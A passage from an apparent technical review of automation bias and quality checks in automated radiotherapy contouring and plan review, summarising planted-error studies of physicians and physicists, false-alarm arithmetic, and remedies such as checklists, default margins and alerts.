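Some of these errors are obvious once the reviewer reaches the right slice. Others are hard to see because the contour is smooth and has a believable shape. People who draw by hand work slice by slice, and careless work often looks ragged from the side, so reviewers learn to treat raggedness as a warning. Many programs, however, tidy their output before anyone sees it. One commercial product trims the ends of each structure, smooths the surface, removes stray pieces and fills in between slices. This corrects real defects, but it can also remove visible signs of error. A prostate contour that extends 6 mm into the bladder may look as neat as a correct one, so the reviewer has to compare the contour with the anatomy and ignore how tidy it is.

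An existing line also changes the reviewer's task from deciding where the boundary is to deciding only whether the line is clearly wrong. On a CT scan, there is little contrast between the prostate and the front of the rectum, so a line there that is several millimetres out may not look clearly wrong.

Reviewers can also miss obvious errors. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) planted errors in contours for the Radiation Planning Assistant, the Houston system whose risk scores were discussed earlier. They told the participating physicists that the study was about usability and did not mention errors. In one case, they deleted ten slices from the target of a patient with cervical cancer. In another, they removed one side of the target on every slice.

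The first physicist found one of the two errors. The team then fixed a software bug that had hidden the warnings about edited contours and started again with three more physicists. It left out the half-missing target this time, because the first physicist had said that judging a target's accuracy was the physician's job. None of the three new physicists noticed the missing slices.

The study included too few physicists for the result to generalize, but their explanations are useful. After uploading the file and matching the structure names, they had to approve the contours, which they often saw as a formality needed to reach the next step. They looked at the slices in a long PDF instead of their usual planning software, and several did not feel comfortable questioning a physician's contours. Even so, they rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5. Nealon and colleagues concluded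 that the physicists' approval should not count as a check on the contours and that a radiation oncologist must review them.

### How much of an error physicians correct

The most detailed experiment on correcting contours was done at University Hospital Essen in Germany. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) asked whether the quality of the starting contour for a bladder cancer target still affects the result after a physician has corrected it, which it should not if review works perfectly.

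The bladder fills and changes shape within minutes, so a target drawn on one scan may not fit the next. The team took pairs of scans from the same treatment session and used three methods to transfer the target from the first scan to the second:

- The contour-based method stretched the target to follow changes in the outlines of the bladder and rectum.
- The hybrid method used those outlines and also the brightness of the image.
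- The copying method lined up the two scans and moved the target across without changing its shape.

The researchers screened 213 treatment sessions for places where the first two methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. They chose 13 patches of the target's surface, each 1 to 25 cm² and close to a fixed landmark such as the pubic bone. They used the landmark to determine where each patch should be on the second scan.

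Thirteen physicians then corrected the targets with the two scans side by side. Each worked through ten cases in each of three sessions of up to 100 minutes, and saw every case once with each method's contour. The order was random, and the physicians did not know which method had produced each contour.

The main comparison was between the contour-based and hybrid methods. With 13 patches and 13 physicians, there were 169 pairs. In 151 of them (89%), the method whose contour was further from the truth before correction was still further from it afterwards. Physicians had noticed something, because they changed the worse contour more in 119 pairs, but usually not by enough.

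The 151 pairs show that the starting contour mattered but not how much. Even if physicians removed nine-tenths of every error, the worse contour might usually remain slightly worse. A more useful result is the slope of the line relating the error after correction to the error before. A slope of 0 would mean that the final error did not depend on the starting one, and a slope of 1 that physicians removed none of it. The average was 0.70. For a contour that starts 10 mm from the correct position, the slopes predict:

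| Who corrects the contour | Slope | Error left from 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective physician | 0.43 | 4.3 mm |
| An average physician | 0.70 | 7.0 mm |
| The least effective physician | 1.03 | 10.3 mm |
| All 13 physicians, combined into one consensus contour | 0.62 | 6.2 mm |

Individual corrections varied around these predictions by about 2 mm (one standard deviation). The slope of 1.03 is within the margin of error of 1, so on average that physician's edits left the errors unchanged rather than making them worse.

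Experience helped a little. Physicians who had been contouring for at least two years had slopes 0.12 to 0.13 lower than those with less experience, a difference of just over 1 mm for a 10 mm error. Those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four. Individuals differed much more than these groups did, so experience is a poor predictor of how well a physician reviews contours.

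Combining the contours of all 13 physicians into a consensus barely reduced the error. If their mistakes had been independent, some too far in and some too far out, most would have cancelled out. They didn't because every physician had started from the same incorrect contour and moved it too little.

Guberina and colleagues then estimated the dose to the small pieces of true target that lay outside the drawn contour. They used a measure that gives most weight to the coldest part of each piece. For the contour-based method with a 3 mm safety margin, 38% of the pieces received less than 95% of the intended dose before correction. After correction, using the consensus contours, the share was:

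| Safety margin | Pieces below 95% of the intended dose |
|---|---|
| 3 mm | 23% |
| 5 mm | 15% |
| 7 mm | 8% |

These pieces were small, typically 1.4% of the target, so nearly all of the target still received enough dose. But even a small cold spot can let a tumour survive. Daily adaptation is partly meant to shrink the margins, which for bladder cancer are often more than 10 mm, but they can shrink less if they must also cover errors that reviewers leave uncorrected. These errors will partly even out over the course of treatment if they fall in different places each day, but not if the software makes the same mistake every day.

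The study was limited to one hospital. Because the team chose patches where the methods disagreed strongly, the results show how physicians handle large local errors but not how common those errors are. On the rest of the surface, the two methods typically differed by only 1.8 mm, and the physicians' edits removed about a quarter of that difference. This pattern is similar, although the researchers had no true position for comparison.

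The methods are also less like modern AI than the title suggests. AI drew the bladder and rectum on the second scan, but conventional image registration transferred the target contour to it. Software that draws the target directly may make different mistakes, which physicians may find easier or harder to correct.

The reason the physicians corrected so little is also unclear. None of them drew the targets from scratch, so the study cannot show how accurate their contours would have been without a starting contour. They may have trusted the computer, anchored on its line or run short of time. Part of a bladder target has no visible edge, and a physician who is unsure where it lies may reasonably move a doubtful line only part of the way. But whatever the reason, the starting contour influenced the result, because each physician saw the same patch with different starting contours and finished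 in different places.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most studies of edited contours measure whether clinicians agree with each other. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 of these studies in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*. In nearly all of them, clinicians agreed more when they edited the same automatic contour than when they drew their own. Departments often cite this as a benefit of the software, which it is if the automatic contour is right, but clinicians who start from the same contour will agree more even if it is wrong.

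Suppose two oncologists are locating one edge of a prostate. By hand, one draws it 3 mm too far out and the other 3 mm too far in. They disagree by 6 mm, but each is only 3 mm from the truth. Now the software draws the edge 5 mm too far out. If each final contour is a mixture of 70% software and 30% personal judgement, roughly as in Essen, the results are:

- First oncologist: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 mm too far out
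- Second oncologist: 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.6 mm too far out

The disagreement between the two contours has fallen from 6 mm to 1.8 mm, but their average error has risen from 3 mm to 3.5 mm. Both errors are now in the same direction, so a colleague comparing the contours would see little reason for concern.

Something like this may have happened in an Iranian study of prostate cancer, *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025). Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, drew contours by hand and then, two months later, edited contours from a commercial AI product. A panel of three experts drew a consensus reference. The agreement figures come from 15 patients, and the comparison with the reference includes ten more patients. All the scores in the table are Dice coefficients, where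 1 means identical contours.

| Comparison | Target | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the oncologists, drawing by hand | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Between the oncologists, editing AI contours | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Unedited AI contour and reference | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist and reference, by hand → edited | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| Second oncologist and reference, by hand → edited | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.94 |

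With the AI contours, the two oncologists agreed with each other much more about the target, but both of their contours were slightly further from the reference than when they drew the target themselves. For the rectum, one oncologist's contours were further from the reference and the other's were no closer. Both oncologists' contours got closer only for the bladder, which has a clear edge.

Both oncologists improved the AI's target contours, but their edits closed only about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between those contours and the ones they had already drawn by hand for the same patients. Because they had shown they could do better, this is stronger evidence of anchoring or automation bias than agreement with the AI alone would be, although two people using one product can't show how common such bias is.

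The study's distance measurements are less convincing than its overlap scores. By the 95th-percentile distance, each oncologist's hand-drawn target was on average less than 6 mm from the reference, but the two oncologists' targets were 15.9 mm from each other. The additional patients and the way this measure works might explain some of the discrepancy, but it is large enough to warrant caution about the distances.

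Many other studies could not have detected an error that all their reviewers shared. Casati and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT images*, asked five oncologists to edit the same contours and then compared each version with a consensus of all five. Any mistake that all five left in place became part of the consensus. The edited contours were closer to their consensus than hand-drawn contours were to theirs, which shows greater agreement but not greater accuracy. According to Darby and colleagues, only the study by Arjmandi and colleagues explicitly assessed automation bias.

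Some studies also left little time between a clinician's manual and edited contours for the same patient, in one case only a week. Clinicians who remember their manual contours may reproduce them when editing, which could make the software's influence look smaller than it is.

### When the missing edits may not matter

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may instead have seen the remaining errors and judged them too small to affect the treatment. That would be a sensible way to save time, and the College's advice to edit only what affects the plan would allow it. Nobody interviewed the oncologists about their decisions, so we cannot tell from the contours alone which explanation is correct.

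The team also tested how the contours affected dose, using four-beam plans with a prescription of 70 Gy. It first took plans designed for the reference contours and calculated the dose inside the other contours. The AI-based targets received better dose coverage than the hand-drawn ones, even though they matched the reference less closely. For the first oncologist, the dose reaching at least 95% of the PTV averaged 59 Gy with edited AI contours and 46 Gy with hand-drawn ones.

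The reason is that the edited contours were too small around the middle of the prostate, so they fit inside the high-dose area, while the hand-drawn contours were too large there and extended beyond it. A target that leaves out part of the prostate can score well because the test doesn't count the missing tissue. A department that relied on the test alone could therefore prefer contours that are too small, which is the more dangerous error.

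The team designed new plans for each set of contours, and all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. This only weakly supports the benign explanation, because the team appears to have judged each plan by the contours used to make it, and a plan can fully cover a prostate contour that is too small. The safety margins of 5 to 10 mm would probably have covered most of the missing tissue, but smaller margins might not.

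The evidence for organs is better. *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy for head and neck cancer*, a prospective study of 25 patients, used the software's organ contours to design new plans and measured the dose to the organs as clinicians had drawn them. The differences were mostly negligible, with one outlier in the spinal cord that the researchers did not consider critical. This comes close to the strict dose test described in the previous section. But every plan used the clinicians' targets, so the results do not show whether errors in an automatic target would be equally harmless.

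Casati and colleagues tested directly for bias and found none. Four oncologists judged whether contours were acceptable without knowing who had drawn them or how. Each reviewed contours they had drawn by hand and automatic contours they had edited, mixed with colleagues' work. If editing had made them accept bad contours, they should later have rejected more of the edited contours than of the hand-drawn ones. In 96 paired judgements, they accepted 89 edited contours and 85 hand-drawn ones.

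This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test was weak. In 84 of the pairs, the oncologist gave both contours the same verdict, so the result depends on the other 12. A contour can also be several millimetres out and still look acceptable, especially to someone with the same habits as the person who drew it. The software was also atlas-based, so its mistakes may have been easier to notice than those of newer products.

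The study also shows why departments accept the risk. Editing the automatic pelvic contours took an average of 19.5 minutes, compared with 35.5 minutes to draw them by hand. The time saved was greatest for the femoral heads (74%), which are easy to check, and least for the rectum (32%).

In a randomised study included in Darby and colleagues' review, trainee doctors either edited atlas-based contours or drew their own for 40 patients with head and neck cancer, and senior doctors then corrected the contours. Editing gave higher overlap scores than drawing for the brainstem and spinal cord, lower scores for the mouth, and the same scores for the parotid glands. If the trainees' contours were scored against the corrected versions, errors that the senior doctors also missed would not have lowered the scores.

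The benign explanation is therefore plausible for many organs, especially those with clear edges or far from the target. It is much less plausible for the targets themselves. In the Essen experiment, physicians left errors uncorrected that reduced the dose to some of the missed tissue, and there is little evidence that reviewers can tell which errors will have this effect.

### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them?

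The College suggests several ways to reduce automation bias, including checklists, independent review and comparing the software's contour with the approved one. Few of these have been tested with errors deliberately added to contours.

The closest evidence on checklists comes from *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*. One of its planted errors was a CTV that did not match the prescription. With the checklist, the share of physicists who found this error rose from 50% to 100%, and the share of trainee doctors rose from 0% to 17%. The paper attributes the difference between the groups to experience, because targets that follow groups of lymph nodes are difficult to recognise by eye. A checklist seems to help people who know what a correct target looks like but forget to check, so departments should not expect it to replace training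 for inexperienced reviewers.

A second review ought to help, but only if it is independent. Someone who opens a contour that a colleague has already edited sees the same line and also knows that an expert has approved it. The consensus of 13 physicians in Essen still had a slope of 0.62, so one more reviewer who starts from the software's contour would probably do little to reduce this kind of error. Peer review of whole plans also misses errors. In a study cited by Baroudi and colleagues, physicians at group review meetings missed 45% of simulated plan errors.

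A second reviewer can still help, by noticing a missing slice or a contour on the wrong side of the neck that the first might have missed through distraction. In a survey, *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, only 19% of respondents said that their clinic had a formal process for physicians to review organ contours. In these clinics, contouring errors that required a new plan were more likely to be found before treatment (35%, against 16% elsewhere). But these were respondents' own reports, and clinics with a formal process may be more careful in other ways.

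For a more independent check, the second person could draw the contour on a few important slices without seeing the first one. For the man with prostate cancer, these might be the top and bottom of the prostate and one slice through the middle. This would take a few minutes and could reveal a shared error that ordinary review would miss. A second program can provide a similar check. Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues found in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* that disagreement between two independently generated contours was a strong sign that one was wrong. The Essen team used the same principle to find its test cases.

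Volume comparisons take little effort because software can calculate them for every patient. If the approved contour has exactly the same volume as the software's draft, the reviewer probably changed nothing, and a colleague can take a second look. A comparison with the usual size of the organ would probably detect ten missing slices, but not a contour of the right size in the wrong place. It also would not detect the errors that remained in Essen, because the missed tissue there typically amounted to 1.4% of the target, far less than the normal variation between patients.

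Uncertainty maps colour the parts of a contour where the software's prediction is least certain, so that reviewers can spend more time there. *Deep ensemble optimized models for probabilistic CTV breast segmentation* describes a map made by combining four models and proposes it as a guide for reviewers. The volume that all four models included was on average 123 cm³ smaller than the volume that at least one included. Their contours differed most at the upper and lower borders of the breast, where clinicians' contours also vary.

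Testing whether such a map improves review is harder. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation in prostate cancer radiotherapy*, four Swedish oncologists edited prostate and rectum contours for 35 patients, first without a map and then with one. Because everyone did the cases in that order, practice or memory could account for any change in their editing. A map could also draw attention away from errors. If the software draws the spinal canal on the chest wall, the map may show no uncertainty there, and a reviewer who concentrates on the coloured areas could be less likely to notice.

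Drawing first is the most direct remedy for anchoring, because the clinician commits to a contour before seeing the software's. The best evidence comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

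Having once reached the right answer therefore did not fully protect the experts. The two-week gap makes this a hard test of the remedy, because they may have forgotten their first estimates. A clinician with both contours on the screen would at least see that they differed and could ask why. But drawing everything first would cancel the time savings that led the department to buy the software. Departments could reserve drawing first for the parts of a target with no visible edge, where reviewers depend most on the automatic contour.

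## Checking prescriptions, margins and finished plans

After a clinician has approved the contours, the software designs a plan, and a medical physicist reviews it before the first fraction. Physicists are good at noticing mismatches between written numbers, such as the planned and prescribed doses. They are much less reliable at finding a wrong safety margin around the target, and a plan with a wrong margin can still meet every dose goal.

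### What a physics plan review covers

The reviewer's main job is to confirm that the plan matches what the oncologist ordered and that the machine can deliver it. Xia, Sintay and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a*, set out the minimum that American physicists should check. For the man having 60 Gy in 20 fractions, their list would include these questions:

- Is this the right patient, and did the planner use the right scan?
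- Does the isocentre match the marks on his skin?
- Do the plan and the record-and-verify system both specify 60 Gy in 20 fractions, and has the oncologist approved them?
- Are the beam settings reasonable, and can the machine move through them without a collision?
- Does a second method of calculating the dose agree with the planning system to within 5%?
- Have the instructions for positioning and daily imaging reached the record-and-verify system?

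Xia and colleagues strongly recommend that physicists open the plan in the planning system instead of relying on a printed report. Radiographers then do their own check before the first treatment and deliberately recheck the most important items, such as the prescription and the isocentre.

Most of this work is comparing the plan with the prescription. Deciding whether the prescription is right for this man is largely up to his oncologist. Xia and colleagues expect a physicist to notice an obvious mistake in the prescription, but they consider judging its accuracy to be beyond a physicist's training and responsibility.

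It is less clear who should check the margin. The oncologist may ask a planner to create the PTV and must then approve it. The planner should check that the PTV looks logical and has no stray voxels. The physicist's list has no item for the size of the margin. In a fully automated process there may be no planner, so getting the margin right depends on the person who typed it in and the oncologist who approved the entry.

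The AAPM report *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy* lists 112 high-risk failures that a reviewer of a new plan might look for. Few people check everything. In 2016 the same task group asked physicists which of 151 possible checks they made on new plans. *AAPM task group report 275.S* (Schofield, Conroy and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,370 replies from the United States and Canada and identified 22 checks on high-risk failures that some groups of physicists made more often than others. Physicists who said that staff could always discuss errors openly made 19 of the 22 more often than those who said staff usually or only sometimes could. Openness may encourage careful checking, or well-run departments may have both.

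Physicists also have limited time. Those who had to move data between different companies' systems checked contours less often, and Schofield and colleagues suggest that confirming the transfer left them less time for this. Automating the transfer might therefore improve contour review, although a survey cannot show that it would.

### How a plan can meet its goals and still be wrong

The goals for a target apply to the PTV, which is the CTV plus the margin. If the margin is wrong, the software designs the plan for the wrong volume and then evaluates it on that same volume.

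A prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, the Houston system discussed earlier, works this way for prostate cancer. The user enters the prescription, the targets and the PTV margins on a form called a service request, and someone with an oncologist's permissions approves it. The software then draws the contours and designs the plan. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, deliberately entered wrong margins for some patients, with this result:

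1. The planning directive calls for a margin of 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm in every other direction, but the user enters 3 mm all round.
2. The software enlarges the CTV by 3 mm and labels the result as the PTV.
3. The optimiser shapes the dose to cover that volume.
4. The software measures the dose to the same volume, and the plan meets its goal.

Court and colleagues then measured the dose that the same plans gave to the PTV that the directive required. The table gives the median dose that at least 98% of each target received.

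| Target | Goal | PTV as entered | PTV the directive required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

All three targets meet their dose goals on the volume the software used but miss them on the correct one. The prostate misses its goal by only 0.8 Gy and the lymph nodes by nearly 3 Gy. This shortfall is at the edge of the PTV, so the prostate may still receive the full dose if it stays exactly in place every day. It risks being underdosed on days when it moves further than the smaller margin allows.

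The other numbers in the plan would not reveal the error. A smaller target keeps the high dose further from the rectum, so the organ doses would probably look better than usual. A second dose calculation would agree with the first, and a test on the machine would show that it delivers the plan as designed. The beam settings would also look normal, unlike those in several of the accidents described earlier.

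Entering the wrong prescription dose has a similar effect, since the software will design a plan for 66 Gy if someone enters 66 instead of 60. But the reviewer can compare the entered dose with the oncologist's written prescription, which states the correct dose.

Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, tested whether planning systems based on language models would flag requests for head and neck cancer that no plan could satisfy. Some requests were contradictory as written, requiring at least 78 Gy to nearly all of the target but no more than 77 Gy anywhere in the body. Using a large commercial model, the systems referred nearly all of these for human review. In other requests, the conflict depended on how much of the target overlapped the jawbone. One system, which used the model only to read the request and an ordinary script to make the plan, referred half of these. Another, in which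 the model did all the planning, referred a quarter. In each of the 15 cases it missed, this second system submitted a plan with a list of unmet goals but did not report that the request was impossible.

A reviewer could at least follow up those unmet goals. With the 3 mm margin, the reviewer has no such clue, because 3 mm is a possible value, the request contains no contradiction and the plan meets its target goals. The system could detect the mistake only if it had the department's intended margin.

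### How many errors physicists caught in earlier studies

Three older studies give very different figures for the physics plan review, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2012 | Recorded incidents that a physics review could have detected | 63% |
| Gopan, 2016 | Detectable errors that went through a real review and were caught there | 38% |
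| Gopan, 2018 | Planted errors that physicists found in mock charts | 67% |

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, examined the 292 potentially most serious of 4,407 incidents reported at two American academic clinics. They assessed which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. The physics plan review could have detected 63%, and no other check reached 50%. Seven checks in combination could have detected 97%. The best combination included the physics review, the oncologist's review of the plan, a pause by radiographers before treatment, a weekly chart check and measurements of the radiation leaving the patient.

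These figures describe what the checks could have found if staff had carried them out perfectly. Later papers have sometimes treated them as what the checks actually found. For example, *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) states that the combined checks detected 97% of errors before they affected a patient.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied three years of potentially serious near misses at one institution. In 125 of these, an error that reached the physics review could have been detected there. Physicists caught 47 (38%) at the review, and the rest were found later. The true detection rate could be higher or lower, because incident data leave out errors that were never reported or discovered.

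Planting errors avoids this problem. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock charts and had eight physicists review them. Not every physicist saw every chart, so there were 113 chances to find an error. The physicists found the error in 67% of these (95% confidence interval 58 to 75%).

Detection rates varied widely between errors. Physicists noticed 92% of the time when the planned dose differed from the prescribed dose, but none noticed when the plan used the wrong CT scan. They found a wrong isocentre 93% of the time if it appeared in the reference image that the computer makes from the scan, but only 38% of the time if the planner had put it in the wrong place in the planning system. Very few physicists were tested on each error, so these percentages are rough, but the 67% average is clearly a poor guide to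 how well a review will catch any particular mistake.

Reviewers still miss errors. In *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026), software found errors, mostly minor, in about 37% of 159 plans that had already passed a physicist's review.

### Five physicists and 20 automated prostate plans

Court and colleagues tested how well physicists review plans that software has made from start to finish, which the older studies had not done. They used automated plans for 20 former prostate patients, ten typical and ten with difficult anatomy. Five plans contained planted errors. One had a dose of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, three had a margin of 3 mm all round, and one had both errors.

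Five physicists from the same institution, with between three months and ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in a commercial planning system. They had the planning directive, which stated the correct doses and margins, but not the service request, which contained the values the user had entered. The team left out the service request because it assumed that reviewers might not look at it, and did not tell the physicists that the study was about margins.

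Counting the planted cases and converting the published percentages gives these results for the margins:

| Physicist | Wrong margins found (of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (of 16) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Did not assess margins |
| B | 0 | 0 | Did not assess margins |
| C | 4 | 6 | 63% |
| D | 4 | 11 | 31% |
| E | 4 | 14 | 13% |

Physicists C, D and E found every wrong margin, but they also flagged 31 of the 48 correct ones they reviewed between them. Their combined specificity, the share of correct plans they passed, was about 35%. Experience made no visible difference to whether a physicist found the errors.

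Finding all four errors is weaker evidence of skill when a physicist flags nearly every plan. Physicist E flagged 14 of 16 plans, and flagging at random at that rate would have caught all four errors 59% of the time. The same calculation gives 22% for physicist D and 2% for physicist C. Only physicist C's result is good evidence that the physicist can tell wrong margins from right ones.

The physicists did better with prescriptions. Four of the five found the wrong dose among the first ten patients, and three found the one among the second ten. That makes seven detections out of a possible ten, or 70%, although the paper's headline figure is 80%. The text refers to two wrong prescriptions in the second group, but the list of cases shows only one, and the counts would not give 80% even with two. It may matter more that the physicists never flagged a correct prescription as wrong in 90 checks.

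Margins are harder to check because the reviewer has to measure them. Two of the three physicists who assessed margins used the planning system's measuring tool. They had to judge the distance between two curved surfaces in three dimensions, and some of the structures were small. The other physicist recreated the PTV by expanding the CTV again. But the Radiation Planning Assistant had used a different company's software for the original expansion, and two systems can produce slightly different outlines from the same margin. Court and colleagues think agreement to within 1 mm is a reasonable expectation, but the planted error behind the prostate was only 1 mm.

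The team tried two ways to make the errors easier to see. For the second ten patients, it added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of each PTV. Physicists A and B still missed the plans labelled as non-standard, and physicists C, D and E still flagged many of those labelled as standard. Court and colleagues concluded that the labels had no effect. Physicists C, D and E passed more of the correct plans with labels (11 of 24) than without them (6 of 24), but the labelled plans were for different patients and the physicists had had more practice by then. The physicists probably didn't expect to find margin information in a structure's name.

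The team then returned to the first ten patients and added a reference outline 5 mm outside the CTV in every direction. Specificity did not improve. The outline was awkward to use for the prostate, because a correct PTV should lie 1 mm inside it at the back and 1 mm outside it everywhere else, while a wrong one would lie 2 mm inside it all the way round. Reviewers therefore still had to judge differences of a millimetre or two by eye. One physicist who had previously ignored margins started to flag them in this round, after learning that they were a concern.

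The physicists commented on poor contours, unmet dose limits, a metal hip whose density nobody had corrected and several other problems, so they were not careless. Two of them did not think it was their job to check the margin, and the practice guideline partly supports that view.

Court and colleagues argue that a larger study would be unlikely to change their conclusion. This is partly reasonable, because a few failures are enough to show that a check is unreliable. But the specificity figures come from three people at one hospital and could be very different elsewhere. The design also made the task harder than necessary. With the service request open, a reviewer could have compared "3 mm" with the directive, much as the physicists compared doses. The study tested a review of the finished plan alone, which may be how many busy departments would do it.

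### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms are a bigger problem in a clinic than in an experiment, because real errors are rarer. In the experiment, one plan in five had a wrong margin. Suppose that in a clinic it is one in 100, and that the reviewer finds every wrong margin but has a specificity of 31%, like physicist D. In 1,000 plans:

- 10 plans have a wrong margin, and the reviewer flags all 10.
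- 990 plans have a correct margin, and the reviewer flags 69% of them, or 683.
- Of the 693 flags, only 10 are right, which is 1.4%.

In the experiment, 4 of physicist D's 15 flags (27%) were correct. The physicist's skill is the same in both cases, and only the number of errors differs. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms in 1,000 plans | Share of alarms that are right |
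|---|---|---|
| 13% | 861 | 1.1% |
| 31% | 683 | 1.4% |
| 63% | 366 | 2.7% |
| 99% | 10 | 50% |

Even the best of the three physicists would be wrong in about 36 of every 37 alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the reviewer would have to pass 99% of correct plans, which is hard when using a measuring tool to look for a difference of a few millimetres.

Each alarm takes staff time and may delay a treatment. A planner who rechecks dozens of margins and finds nothing wrong will expect the next alarm to be false too, and will usually be right. Staff at Edinburgh overruled a correct warning because they believed the checking program handled their technique badly. A human reviewer who flags two plans out of three could create the same expectation. An alarm about the prescription deserves more trust, since the physicists in Court's study raised no false alarms about prescriptions.

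### Several checks in a row

No department relies on the physics review alone. The oncologist, the physicist and the radiographers all look at the plan before treatment, and an error has to get past all of them. Suppose that each catches 65% of errors, close to the rate in Gopan's mock charts. If the three checks are independent, they would reduce 1,000 errors as follows:

| After | Errors remaining |
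|---|---|
| First check | 350 |
| Second check | 123 |
| Third check | 43 |

Each check on its own misses 35% of the errors, but only about 4% get past all the checks and reach the patient. This is the main argument for having several imperfect checks.

The result assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an error missed by one person is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If all three people catch the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, the second and third checks add nothing, and 35% of errors still get through. This is close to what happened in Edinburgh, where two radiographers made the same mistake at separate desks.

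The calculation also fails for errors that nobody looks for. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 errors are wrong margins and that none of the three people checks margins. All 50 reach the patient, along with about 41 of the other 950. Three more checks of the same kind would reduce the 41 to about 2 but still miss all 50 wrong margins. A department in this position needs one person or program to measure the margin.

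Ford and colleagues found something similar in real incidents. Adding more than seven checks did not raise the combined detection rate above 97%, because none of the standard checks could have detected the remaining errors. They also found that testing a plan on the machine before treatment added little. Such tests are still useful, because one revealed the open beam in New York, but they cannot show that someone entered the wrong margin.

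Two of the five physicists in Court's team did not assess margins. If a department with a similar team assigned each plan to one physicist at random, no physicist would check the margin for 40% of patients. The paperwork would not show which patients these were, because every plan would carry a physicist's approval.

### Better forms, defaults and alerts

A department can try to prevent a wrong entry, make it easier to notice immediately, or help a later reviewer find it. The best evidence on improving a form comes from the 2023 hazard tests by Nealon and colleagues, in which physicists failed to notice missing contour slices. In another part of that study, trainee oncologists compared ten service requests with the patients' prescriptions. One request had the wrong dose, and another, for a patient with head and neck cancer, had the wrong lymph node groups selected.

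Four trainees each reviewed requests containing two errors, a wrong dose and wrong lymph nodes. All four noticed the wrong dose, but two missed the wrong nodes, for an overall detection rate of 75%. They said the form showed the nodes in a condensed list, which made mistakes easy to overlook. The team rearranged the list to separate the left and right sides of the neck. Five new trainees then reviewed the same requests, and all of them found both errors.

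The rise from 75% to 100% therefore concerns the choice of lymph nodes, not the dose. It is also a small result. Two of the nine trainees missed the error, and if the redesign had made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that both were in the first group. But the change was easy to make, all five preferred the new form, and it addressed the problem the first group had described.

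Reviewers can also notice an error and still approve the scan. In a third part of the study, five radiographers reviewed planning scans with three planted errors, including a misplaced isocentre. Four found and rejected all three. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but was distracted by the surroundings and approved the scans anyway. The review form already asked six yes-or-no questions, but also requiring a reason for each approval might have prevented this.

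Court and colleagues asked the participants which remedies for margin errors they thought would work. The top choice was a default margin for each institution, so that users do not have to enter one. The second was an alert, shown when someone changes the default, warning that margin errors are hard to catch later. The team is adding both to the Radiation Planning Assistant. The ranking comes from a discussion, not a test, but it makes sense to prefer remedies that take effect while the user can still correct the entry.

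Default margins have their own risks. If a patient needs an unusual margin, the user has to remember to change the default, and an unchanged default looks normal to a reviewer, as with the default prescriptions in the risk analysis by Kisling and colleagues. A wrong default would also affect every patient until somebody noticed. Departments should check the default margins when they commission the software and after each upgrade.

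An alert avoids some of these problems because it appears only when the user does something unusual. But if a department treats many patients with non-standard margins, staff will see the alert often and may learn to click through it. The alert would also not appear when a user keeps the standard margin for a patient who needs a different one.

Manual checks become less useful when earlier steps prevent most errors, because a larger share of the alarms are false. If defaults reduce wrong margins from one in 100 plans to one in 1,000, about one in 690 alarms from a reviewer with physicist D's specificity would be correct. A department that prevents most margin errors should probably stop asking physicists to estimate margins by eye and use a more exact method to catch the few that remain.

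### Checklists and training

The 2022 study by Nealon and colleagues tested whether a checklist could improve the review of automated plans from the same system. Eight physicists reviewed ten plans in their usual way. After a two-week break, they reviewed ten different plans with a checklist. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned medical physics trainees to review ten plans with or without a shorter checklist. Half the plans in each set contained an error, such as treatment on the wrong side or a badly scaled dose.

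| Reviewers | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 8 physicists | 27 of 40 errors (68%) | 35 of 40 errors (88%) |
| Trainees (8 without, 6 with) | 21 of 40 errors (53%) | 21 of 30 errors (70%) |

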